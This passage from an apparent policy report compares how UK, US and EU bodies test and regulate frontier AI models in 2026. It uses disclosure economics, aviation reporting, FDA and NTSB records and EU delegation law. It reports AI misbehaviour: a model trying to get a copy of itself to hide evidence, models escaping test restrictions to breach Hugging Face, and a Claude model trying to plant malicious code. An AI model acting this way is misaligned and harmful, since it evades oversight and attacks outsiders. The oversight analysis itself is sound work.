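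The Commission also has a legal reason for caution, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the agent incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). It can ask questions while that remains uncertain. To fine a company over the incidents themselves, though, it would have to prove an infringement that could survive in court, and losing its first case would weaken its later threats to fine companies.

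### How the pace compares with the Digital Services Act

Christoph considers the Digital Services Act the closest precedent. That law regulates online platforms, and the Commission enforces it directly against the largest ones. The day counts in the table start from the date the Commission could first enforce each law against the companies concerned.

| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act, general-purpose models |
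|---|---|---|
| Enforcement possible | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First formal information request | 12 October 2023, to X (day 48) | 24 August 2026 (day 22) |
| First formal proceedings | 18 December 2023, against X (day 115) | None by 6 December 2026 (day 126) |
| First binding commitments | 5 August 2024, from TikTok | None |
| First fine | 5 December 2025, €120 million for X | None |

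The AI Office sent its first requests sooner but has already taken longer to open proceedings, though only by 11 days so far. The delay looks slightly worse given the preceding year of dialogue, which gave officials time to learn where the problems were.

It is too early to conclude much from the lack of a fine, since the Commission took more than two years to fine a platform. It got TikTok to change its behaviour much faster. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards programme in the EU. TikTok suspended the programme itself within days, and its promise not to bring it back became binding that August. The threat worked quickly because it concerned one feature that TikTok could switch off. An AI developer may have no such easy concession to offer if the problem is how its model behaves.

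### Effects on developers' conduct

The Commission has much broader legal powers to inspect an AI company than British or American testers have. In its first four months with those powers, it publicly used only the power to ask questions, and there is little evidence yet that the questions changed what any developer did.

The Code of Practice may have had more effect, since signatories have to write down how they manage systemic risk. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before the code existed, so not all of this documentation is due to the code. OpenAI and Anthropic may also report new precautions in their replies about the hacking incidents. It will be hard to tell how much of that is due to the Commission, because both companies had strong reasons of their own to prevent another incident.

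The training-data summaries offer a cleaner test of whether the threat of a fine works, because they are public and the Commission knows which companies had failed to publish one by August. If those companies publish after a formal request, having ignored an informal one, the threat of a fine is the most likely explanation. The Commission does not appear to have announced how many have published.

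## Does compulsion make developers more candid?

The European Commission can fine a developer for a misleading answer, and the British institute can't. Some people see this as an advantage for the institute. They argue that developers hold the most important information and will share more of it with a body that can't punish them, so such a body will judge the risks better.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) took this view when ministers were planning an AI bill. It recommended making the British institute more independent of politicians but advised against turning it into a regulator, arguing that this would undermine its position as a trusted technical body. People from Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic contributed to the paper, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it.

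### Why a body without sanctions might hear more

Developers hold more of the decisive information about some risks than about others. Government testers can measure a finished model's hacking skill, but they can't see how a model behaved during training or in use inside the company. When METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator in California, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI told it about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Testing the finished model might not have revealed these. Similarly, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test. Apollo evaluates models from inside companies, so it has an interest in the paper's conclusion, but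 it is right about the timing.

The claim that developers talk more freely to a body without powers is harder to defend, because developers fear other things besides punishment. From August to October 2026, METR, which can't fine anyone, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic showed METR a great deal. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, because that evidence could help other AI developers.

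Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused for the same reason and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. A Commons committee has no practical way to punish a company that refuses, but the lack of compulsion evidently did not make Anthropic candid. Anthropic may have doubted that politicians would keep its secrets.

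A defender of the British design can reply that a regulator's promise of confidentiality protects a company less, because the regulator may keep the company's secrets from rivals and still use them against it. OpenAI's behaviour fits this argument. It volunteered information about incidents to METR, while the AI Office found the documents it volunteered about the hacking cases insufficient. But the two cases also differed in other ways. The EU was asking about break-ins for which OpenAI might be liable, and OpenAI had a legal right to stop METR, but not the AI Office, from publishing conclusions that depended on non-public information.

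Even if developers tell a body without powers more, it may not judge better, because a developer that talks freely still chooses what to talk about. Testers can partly make up for this by stating what they did not see. Somebody also has to act on the testers' judgment. The Tony Blair Institute concedes that companies often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them, and suggests that ministers could impose penalties based on evidence from the British institute. This is hard to reconcile with its own case for keeping the institute out of enforcement, because a company has little reason to be more open with the body that collects the evidence than with the minister who imposes the penalty.

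### When silence gives a developer away

The candour argument assumes that a developer will keep quiet unless it feels safe. Two papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain why it may reveal everything without protection or compulsion. The informed party in these papers can stay silent but can't lie, and unlike the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model, it can prove what it knows.

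Suppose again that a model's danger is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and that the government sets strictness equal to the danger it expects. The developer has test results that prove the exact figure and wants as little strictness as possible. If the government treated a silent developer as average, at 0.5, every developer with a figure below 0.5 would publish. Those still silent would have an average danger of 0.75, so the government would raise strictness for them to 0.75, and everyone below that would publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only a developer with a danger of exactly 1 has nothing to gain by publishing.

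The government has to know that the results exist. Ronald Dye's 1985 paper *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* examined what happens when it doesn't. Suppose a developer has results only half the time and can't prove when it has none. A developer with bad results can then pass for one that never ran the test.

Let t be the strictness that the government applies to silent developers. A developer with results publishes them if they are below t and hides them if they are above it. Out of every two developers, one has no results, and its danger averages 0.5. The other has results and hides them with probability 1 − t, in which case its danger averages (1 + t)/2. The government's best estimate for a silent developer is therefore

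t = [0.5 + (1 − t)(1 + t)/2] / [1 + (1 − t)]

This simplifies to t² − 4t + 2 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Developers with evidence of danger above 0.586 stay silent, and they make up 41% of those with evidence.

Developers that hide results have models with an average danger of 0.79 but face strictness of only 0.586. The government is too strict with developers that really have no results, whose models have an average danger of 0.5. It can't do better, since about 71% of all developers are silent and only 29% of those are hiding anything.

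Companies disclose less than Grossman and Milgrom would predict, even when everyone knows the evidence exists. Before US law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressings labelled them, but many makers of fattier ones did not. Alan Mathios found in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000) that the fattiest dressings lost market share once labels became compulsory. Shoppers had apparently underestimated the fat in unlabelled dressings. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin saw the same mistake in the laboratory, where players who received no report were not suspicious enough. A government institute should be more suspicious than a shopper, but an AI developer also has more excuses for not disclosing. It may not have run the test, it may be protecting a trade secret, or, as possibly happened with Mythos 5.1, its own government may have forbidden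 it to share the model.

### Duties to test and penalties for silence

A duty to test removes the excuse that no results exist. If every developer must run a given test, and the government can check that they did, Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning applies again. The table shows how the example changes as more developers have evidence.

| Developers with evidence | Highest danger they publish | Share of those with evidence who stay silent |
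|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.586 | 41% |
| 75% | 0.667 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.760 | 24% |
| 99% | 0.909 | 9% |
| 100% | 1 | 0% |

Even when nine in ten developers have results, about a quarter of those developers can still hide them. A duty that has many exemptions or that officials rarely check would therefore achieve less than it appears to.

The government could instead punish withholding. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by everything the developer then loses, measured on the same scale as strictness. If half of developers hold evidence and the expected penalty is 0.2, the cutoff rises to about 0.77 and the share of those developers who stay silent falls from 41% to 23%. At 0.5, nobody with evidence gains by hiding it. But if officials discover hidden results only one time in ten, reaching 0.5 requires a loss on discovery of 5, or five times what the developer loses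 in going from no restrictions to the strictest ones. For a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and would lose a year of those sales under the strictest measure, that equals a year's worldwide turnover. The AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover for most large developers. Raising the chance of discovery, through inspections or tips from employees, would reduce the fine needed.

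Both calculations assume that developers have the same evidence whatever the rules. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a duty to disclose can stop a seller from testing. In the example, a developer that may hide bad results has a good reason to test, because it can publish a low figure and withhold a high one. Testing reduces the strictness it can expect by about 0.17. If it must publish whatever it finds, it can expect strictness of 0.5 with or without the test, so even a small cost would deter it from testing. If results above 0.8 also brought an expected penalty of 0.2, even a free test would leave the developer worse off by 0.04 on average.

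According to PulseAugur, METR has acknowledged the same danger in a note on what companies should disclose about frontier models. A duty to test counters this danger only for tests that officials know to require, and nobody can write a rule that obliges engineers to follow up an odd result. Developers have their own reasons to look for problems, since an agent that escapes its test environment can embarrass them badly. But a regulator that punishes every bad finding gives developers a reason not to record them.

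### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

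The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over them, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its database, and sends the reporter a dated receipt. FAA regulations forbid the agency to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA can still escape a fine or suspension. The conditions are strict:

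- the violation was inadvertent, and involved no crime or accident and no lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it

The FAA may still put the violation on record.

NASA has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year, which is good evidence that people will report their own errors in large numbers under these terms, but weaker evidence that they report all kinds of error equally often. NASA warns that the database can't show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. Pilots have the strongest reason to file when they think the FAA has already noticed, for example after straying from an assigned altitude in view of air traffic control. They have little reason to report deliberate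 violations, for which the scheme offers no immunity, and they can't report mistakes they didn't notice.

The scheme supports part of the candour argument, since it depends on separating the body that collects reports from the one that enforces the rules. But pilots value immunity because the FAA can punish them. The British institute has no penalty to waive, and no British regulator of frontier models could waive one for it. Anonymity would also be much harder to provide. An airline pilot is hard to identify among a hundred thousand reports a year, whereas anyone in the industry could probably guess which of a handful of companies had reported a model with an unusual capability. The scheme might suit individual employees of AI companies better than the companies themselves.

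### Private evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, private organisations, which cannot impose penalties, gained more access to two American developers than outsiders had before. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised stronger outside assessment, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access".

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

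METR's study of Anthropic's research, which was already under way, suggests what a company will show evaluators it trusts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, over 11 weeks, METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

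METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish that disagreement.

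OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 16 November) names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens Goodfire's role to contract work.

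Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may publish that it refused, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted by Mowshowitz.

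Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out tighter terms for a six-week pilot. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI declined, and says its access is not "employee-like".

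In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible when the finding would help an attacker, but it also lets the company announce the problem and the fix together.

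### What evaluators see and what officials can demand

An official who writes to a developer has to know roughly what to ask for, while evaluators working on site can find out what exists. They can run a new experiment on a half-trained model the same day, or ask an engineer why a graph dips. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, which a written reply checked by lawyers is unlikely to do. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so officials who received the same files without talking to employees might well have misread them.

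If the Commission used its power to inspect models, its experts would come closer to this kind of access. METR gives technical assistance to the AI Office and works with the British institute, so both can draw on METR's experience. But METR's confidentiality terms presumably prevent it from sharing what it saw.

The AI Office can send legal requests to companies that would never invite an evaluator in, ask them all the same question, and compare the answers. A developer can't narrow a request to avoid an awkward subject or withdraw when it becomes inconvenient, and it risks a fine if its answer is false. Evaluators have no comparable protection. METR warned that its June review of GPT-5.6 Sol was not formal oversight that the public could rely on.

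Officials can also read evidence that the public can't. Trade secrecy is a good reason to keep evidence out of a published report, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator that must protect confidential information. The AI Office could demand the evidence behind METR's findings from Anthropic if it needed it to check whether the company had complied with the Act, whereas Byrne can only ask Anthropic for it.

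It would also know that the evidence exists, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. In Dye's model, a developer can hide bad results because nobody can tell whether it has any. Anthropic can still cite its competitors as the reason for withholding the evidence, but it can no longer hide that the evidence exists.

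## Whose judgment reaches the decision

A tester's finding affects policy only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Other people can first edit it, keep it secret or ignore it. The UK, US and EU differ in who those people are and whether they have to explain themselves.

### Inside the British government

Suppose a tester at the UK institute finds that a new model can break into a well-defended network. She tells the institute's managers, who can take the finding to ministers or to the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend themselves against hackers. A finding can reach the prime minister through very few people. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute listed Jade Leung as both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

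Such links depend on who holds the jobs. The prime minister Leung was then advising left office the following month, and no rule requires a successor to keep the same adviser.

The UK institute has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its priorities, stop a publication or close it without asking Parliament. They have less control over what its scientists conclude. The Civil Service Code obliges officials to base their advice on evidence and not to ignore inconvenient facts, so a minister may reject a finding but can't properly order the staff to change it. The code doesn't require the minister to publish the finding or give reasons for rejecting it.

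Ministers don't have to consult the UK institute before they decide what to do about an AI model, but British law does require them to consult some other scientific advisers. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, they must consult an advisory council before they change the legal classification of a drug, though they don't have to agree with it. In 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed the council's chair, David Nutt, who had publicly criticised the government's policy on cannabis, but Johnson still had to consult the council before reclassifying a drug.

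### The American center in 2026

On paper, the head of the US center reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary. The center has had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

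His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that Fall had resigned, but also cited reports that the White House had ousted him. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run both the center and NIST.

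The center's clearest opportunity to influence a decision came in June, when its own parent department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. According to Transformer, Fall received a briefing on what the models could do, and his office seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. The tests appear to have had little effect on the outcome. Transformer describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former AI adviser David Sacks.

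That account relies partly on unnamed sources, and influence is hard to observe from outside because a test result can alarm an official who never mentions it. But nobody in the federal government had a legal duty to consider the center's findings or to explain why they dismissed them.

Executive Order 14409 also put other agencies between testers and the White House. The NSA director decides when it is appropriate to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies that set up the testing, has lost much of its expertise. The administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

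In October the White House planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters, which cited The Information. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited the two men to co-manage the center. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

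On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites two former officials who spoke anonymously. It also quotes critics who worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because no one has to record who changed a conclusion.

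A serious counterargument is that an office close to the president gets more attention and perhaps more money. In June the center had technical knowledge but too little access to the people making decisions, and an official who works for Kratsios or Cairncross is much more likely to be present when they decide. The British institute has benefited from the same kind of closeness. In the US, such decisions might be made in the president's new Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent.

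But being close to decision-makers helps the experts only if they can deliver unwelcome news without losing their jobs. After two directors left within four months, a new director would have reason to be careful. The money had also not arrived by November, when the center's allocation was still $10 million a year.

### What the center still publishes

The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the order reflected growing concern that models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June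 asking them to let the center publish as far as possible.

The center did not stop completely. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a 21-page report dated 8 July, a month after the reported instruction. It rated the Chinese model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released roughly seven months earlier. Later that month the center and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

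The center has since published guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the center helped write, came out in October and sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for companies whose AI agents do things nobody told them to do. On 24 November, after the Associated Press story, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on the center's draft advice about measuring how much a model helps people do things they could not otherwise do.

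So the claim is too broad if "research" includes guidance on methods, but it is more accurate for test results. In early December, neither the center's page nor NIST's news list showed an assessment of a named model more recent than July's, and the two from July covered Chinese models that anyone can download.

The center may also be leaving things out of the reports it does publish. Khanna's letter of 13 August cites reporting that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer cover propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study them and publish "as appropriate". There is an obvious reason to keep hacking tests secret, but it is hard to see whom the center would protect by withholding a finding that a Chinese chatbot repeats its government's views.

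### Why the Commission decides in the EU

In the EU, the experts and the decision-makers belong to the same institution. If an AI Office specialist thinks a model should leave the market, her proposal goes through the Commission's digital department to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. The Commission's lawyers and other departments comment on it. Formally, all 27 commissioners decide by majority, though they can let one commissioner or a senior official take routine measures in their name. Anyone who handles the proposal can soften or delay it.

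The commissioners who would vote on withdrawing an American model are also responsible for trade with the United States, whose government objects strongly to EU rules for technology companies. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X, the US government barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the country. A commissioner might reasonably consider such consequences before voting, although they have nothing to do with how dangerous the model is.

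The EU treaties require the Commission to state its reasons when it orders a change or imposes a fine, but if it does nothing, the specialist whose proposal did not go forward has no comparable right to an explanation. The scientific panel is in a better position because it can send a qualified alert from outside the Commission's hierarchy.

Alternatively, scientists at an independent agency could make the decisions themselves, but EU case law limits how much decision-making power lawmakers can give such an agency.

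The leading judgment on delegation is *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority was the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, from which the EU developed. It had let two private bodies run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal for steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment under the scheme and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can check against objective criteria. Delegating wide discretion would let the recipient make policy in place of the institution responsible for it.

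Checking whether a training run used more than 10²⁵ operations is an executive task in this sense, since a rule determines the answer. Deciding whether a model's usefulness justifies a small chance of catastrophe is a policy choice. An independent agency could easily do the first, but *Meroni* is a serious obstacle to giving it the second.

The Court was less strict in 2014, in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council*, known as the short-selling case. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. A 2012 EU regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, to ban the practice in an emergency. Britain, then a member state, argued that judging a threat to financial stability required the kind of discretion that *Meroni* ruled out.

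The Court disagreed. The agency could act only if a threat to the markets or the financial system had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, and a ban lapsed after at most three months unless the agency renewed it. The Court found that these conditions limited the agency's discretion enough and that judges could review whether it had respected them.

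In delegation theory's terms, EU law allows capped delegation to an agency but not full delegation. Lawmakers could probably let an AI agency suspend a model for three months if it failed specified tests. Writing the conditions for suspension would be difficult because AI scientists still disagree about which test results should count as dangerous, whereas financial regulators can draw on decades of crises.

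*Meroni* doesn't fully explain why experts have so little formal say under the AI Act, because EU law can give them influence in other ways. Scientists at the European Medicines Agency assess new drugs, and the Commission then takes the legal decision. A 2004 regulation requires the Commission to explain in detail any draft decision that departs from the agency's opinion, and such departures are very rare. The agency thus has most of the real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense of effective control, while the Commission keeps the formal authority. The AI Act does not require such an explanation when the Commission disagrees with its scientific panel.

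### Staff, money and pay

An institution with formal authority can lose real authority if too few of its staff understand the subject. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, days before the new powers took effect. In August the Office sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, so the unit had about one person per company. Other parts of the AI Office can help, but many of their staff work on research funding and encouraging companies to use AI.

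The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is more than four times as many as the present unit has, although the two figures may not cover quite the same work.

The UK institute has 100 or more technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to British public supercomputers. The US center's staff is less than a third the size of the UK institute's, according to Transformer.

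The Associated Press puts the American center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's estimate for 2026 is about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and it puts the British budget at almost six times that amount. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The bill that would put the center into law would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules currently permit.

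Pay affects whom these bodies can hire. In 2025 the UK institute advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000, which is very high for the British civil service. Pay for most American federal scientists is capped a little below $200,000. The AI Office has hired many of its specialists as contract staff, whose basic pay starts at around €50,000 before allowances. They pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax. Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times any of these amounts. Some people accept the lower pay because they believe in the work, but they are also the most likely to leave if nobody listens to them.

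| | UK institute | US center | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total | 36 in the evaluation unit |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | About €46.5 million at its launch, for the whole office |
| Pay for specialists | About £65,000 to £145,000 | Up to just under $200,000 | From around €50,000, plus allowances |
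| Who can stop publication | Ministers | Commerce Department and White House | The Commission |
| Reasons required for rejecting a finding | No | No | Only in a formal decision, such as an order or a fine |

A regulator with strong powers can still depend on a company's own analysis, as the US aviation regulator, the FAA, did when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. No airliner can enter service in the United States without the FAA's approval, but the FAA has far fewer engineers than the manufacturers, and for decades it has let their employees do much of the checking on its behalf. During the 737 MAX approval, Boeing made a flight-control system called MCAS considerably more powerful than the original safety analysis had assumed. Key FAA engineers did not know this, so the FAA's approval relied on Boeing's judgment of MCAS. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed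 346 people.

The AI Office could come to depend on developers' own risk assessments in a similar way. Suppose a company submits a 300-page assessment concluding that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. If the office had enough biologists and engineers, it would repeat the most important tests. Otherwise it would check the document for gaps and, finding none, accept it, so the developer's judgment would determine the Commission's decision.

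The Office can reduce this dependence by hiring outside evaluators and using the scientific panel. It would still need staff who can judge whether an evaluation was done carefully. Some of the best outside evaluators also work with the developers.

Expertise can bring influence even without legal power. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US center. Companies choose what to put in these documents, and some American findings may be classified. Even so, the British institute, which is the larger of the two, seems to have given developers more findings they thought worth acknowledging.

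### How often governments follow advice

It would hardly matter that expert advice isn't binding if decision-makers nearly always followed it. Nobody can work out how often ministers and officials follow advice from the British and American AI institutes, because the institutes don't publish that advice. Two older American advisory systems have left a long public record.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts on some of the medicines it reviews. The members discuss the evidence in public and usually vote, but the FDA decides. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) studied 376 cases from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA departed from its committees' recommendations in 22%. In about three-quarters of these disagreements, the FDA was stricter than the committee.

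In a later study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Joseph Daval and colleagues (2023) examined 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. They found that the FDA's action matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. The agency approved 97% of the new drugs that committees had supported, but rejected only 67% of those they had opposed. When the two disagreed in this study, the FDA was more often the more lenient.

The most likely reason for the difference is timing. When the FDA turns down a drug that a committee supported, the company often returns with more data and gets approval a year or two later. Such a case counts as a disagreement in a study of first decisions, but as an agreement if the study follows the drug for longer.

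Even 88% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two bodies that usually say yes will often agree by chance. If a committee supported 80% of drugs and an agency independently approved 80%, they would agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The FDA's record is clearly better than chance, since a drug's likelihood of approval was 97% after a favourable vote and 33% after an unfavourable one.

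That still doesn't show that the votes changed anything. The committee and the FDA's own scientists look at the same trials, and if a drug plainly works, both will support it. The committee also reads the agency's analysis before it votes, so the FDA may influence its advisers too. To measure the committee's influence, researchers would need to know what the FDA would have done without the vote, which the record doesn't contain.

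The FDA also decides what to ask its advisers. In November 2020 an advisory committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The main question was whether one successful trial was enough evidence that the drug worked when a second trial had failed. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The following June the FDA approved the drug because it removed a protein from patients' brains, a basis for approval that the agency had not asked the committee to consider. Three members resigned. Because the vote was public, everyone could see that the FDA had gone against its advisers, and the agency had to defend itself. If a White House official went against the US center's advice, outsiders would probably never know.

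The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, but can't order anyone to adopt its proposals. It has made roughly 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and by its own count the recipients have accepted more than 80% of those it has closed. That is encouraging for an advisory body, but the NTSB has two advantages over the British institute. It can subpoena evidence, and its recommendations follow real accidents, which makes them much harder to refuse than recommendations based on a test that only suggests a disaster is possible.

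The acceptance rate also doesn't measure how long acceptance takes. After a fatal train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began to recommend automatic systems that stop a train when its driver misses a signal. Congress required them only in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. Advice that took half a century to carry out can still count as a success in the statistics. A much shorter delay would make advice about an AI model useless, because models are out of date within a year or so.

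Advisers can also raise their acceptance rate by asking for less. Suppose an institute believes that 100 measures are necessary but proposes only the 60 it expects ministers to like, and ministers adopt 54. Its acceptance rate is 90%, but the government has adopted only 54% of what the institute thought necessary. An adviser who sometimes proposes unwelcome measures will have a lower acceptance rate but may have more influence.

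When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the US transportation secretary, the law gives the secretary 90 days to answer in writing and explain any refusal, and the answer is public. The secretary can still refuse, but this requirement makes the NTSB harder to ignore. The UK institute and the US center can't require such an answer.

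## The 2026 incidents and proposals for combined designs

In July 2026, AI models attacked outsiders during two tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI ran one of the tests, and its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK institute ran the other, in which a Claude model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Several organisations have proposed combining government testing with legal power, and the two incidents can be used to check what each proposal would have changed.

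### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had given its models hacking exercises and cut them off from the internet. Some of the models got around the restriction and looked for the answers on Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

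| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models in training reach the internet despite the restrictions | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the evaluation continues | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and testing later resumes | OpenAI's security team, which did not see the wider problem |
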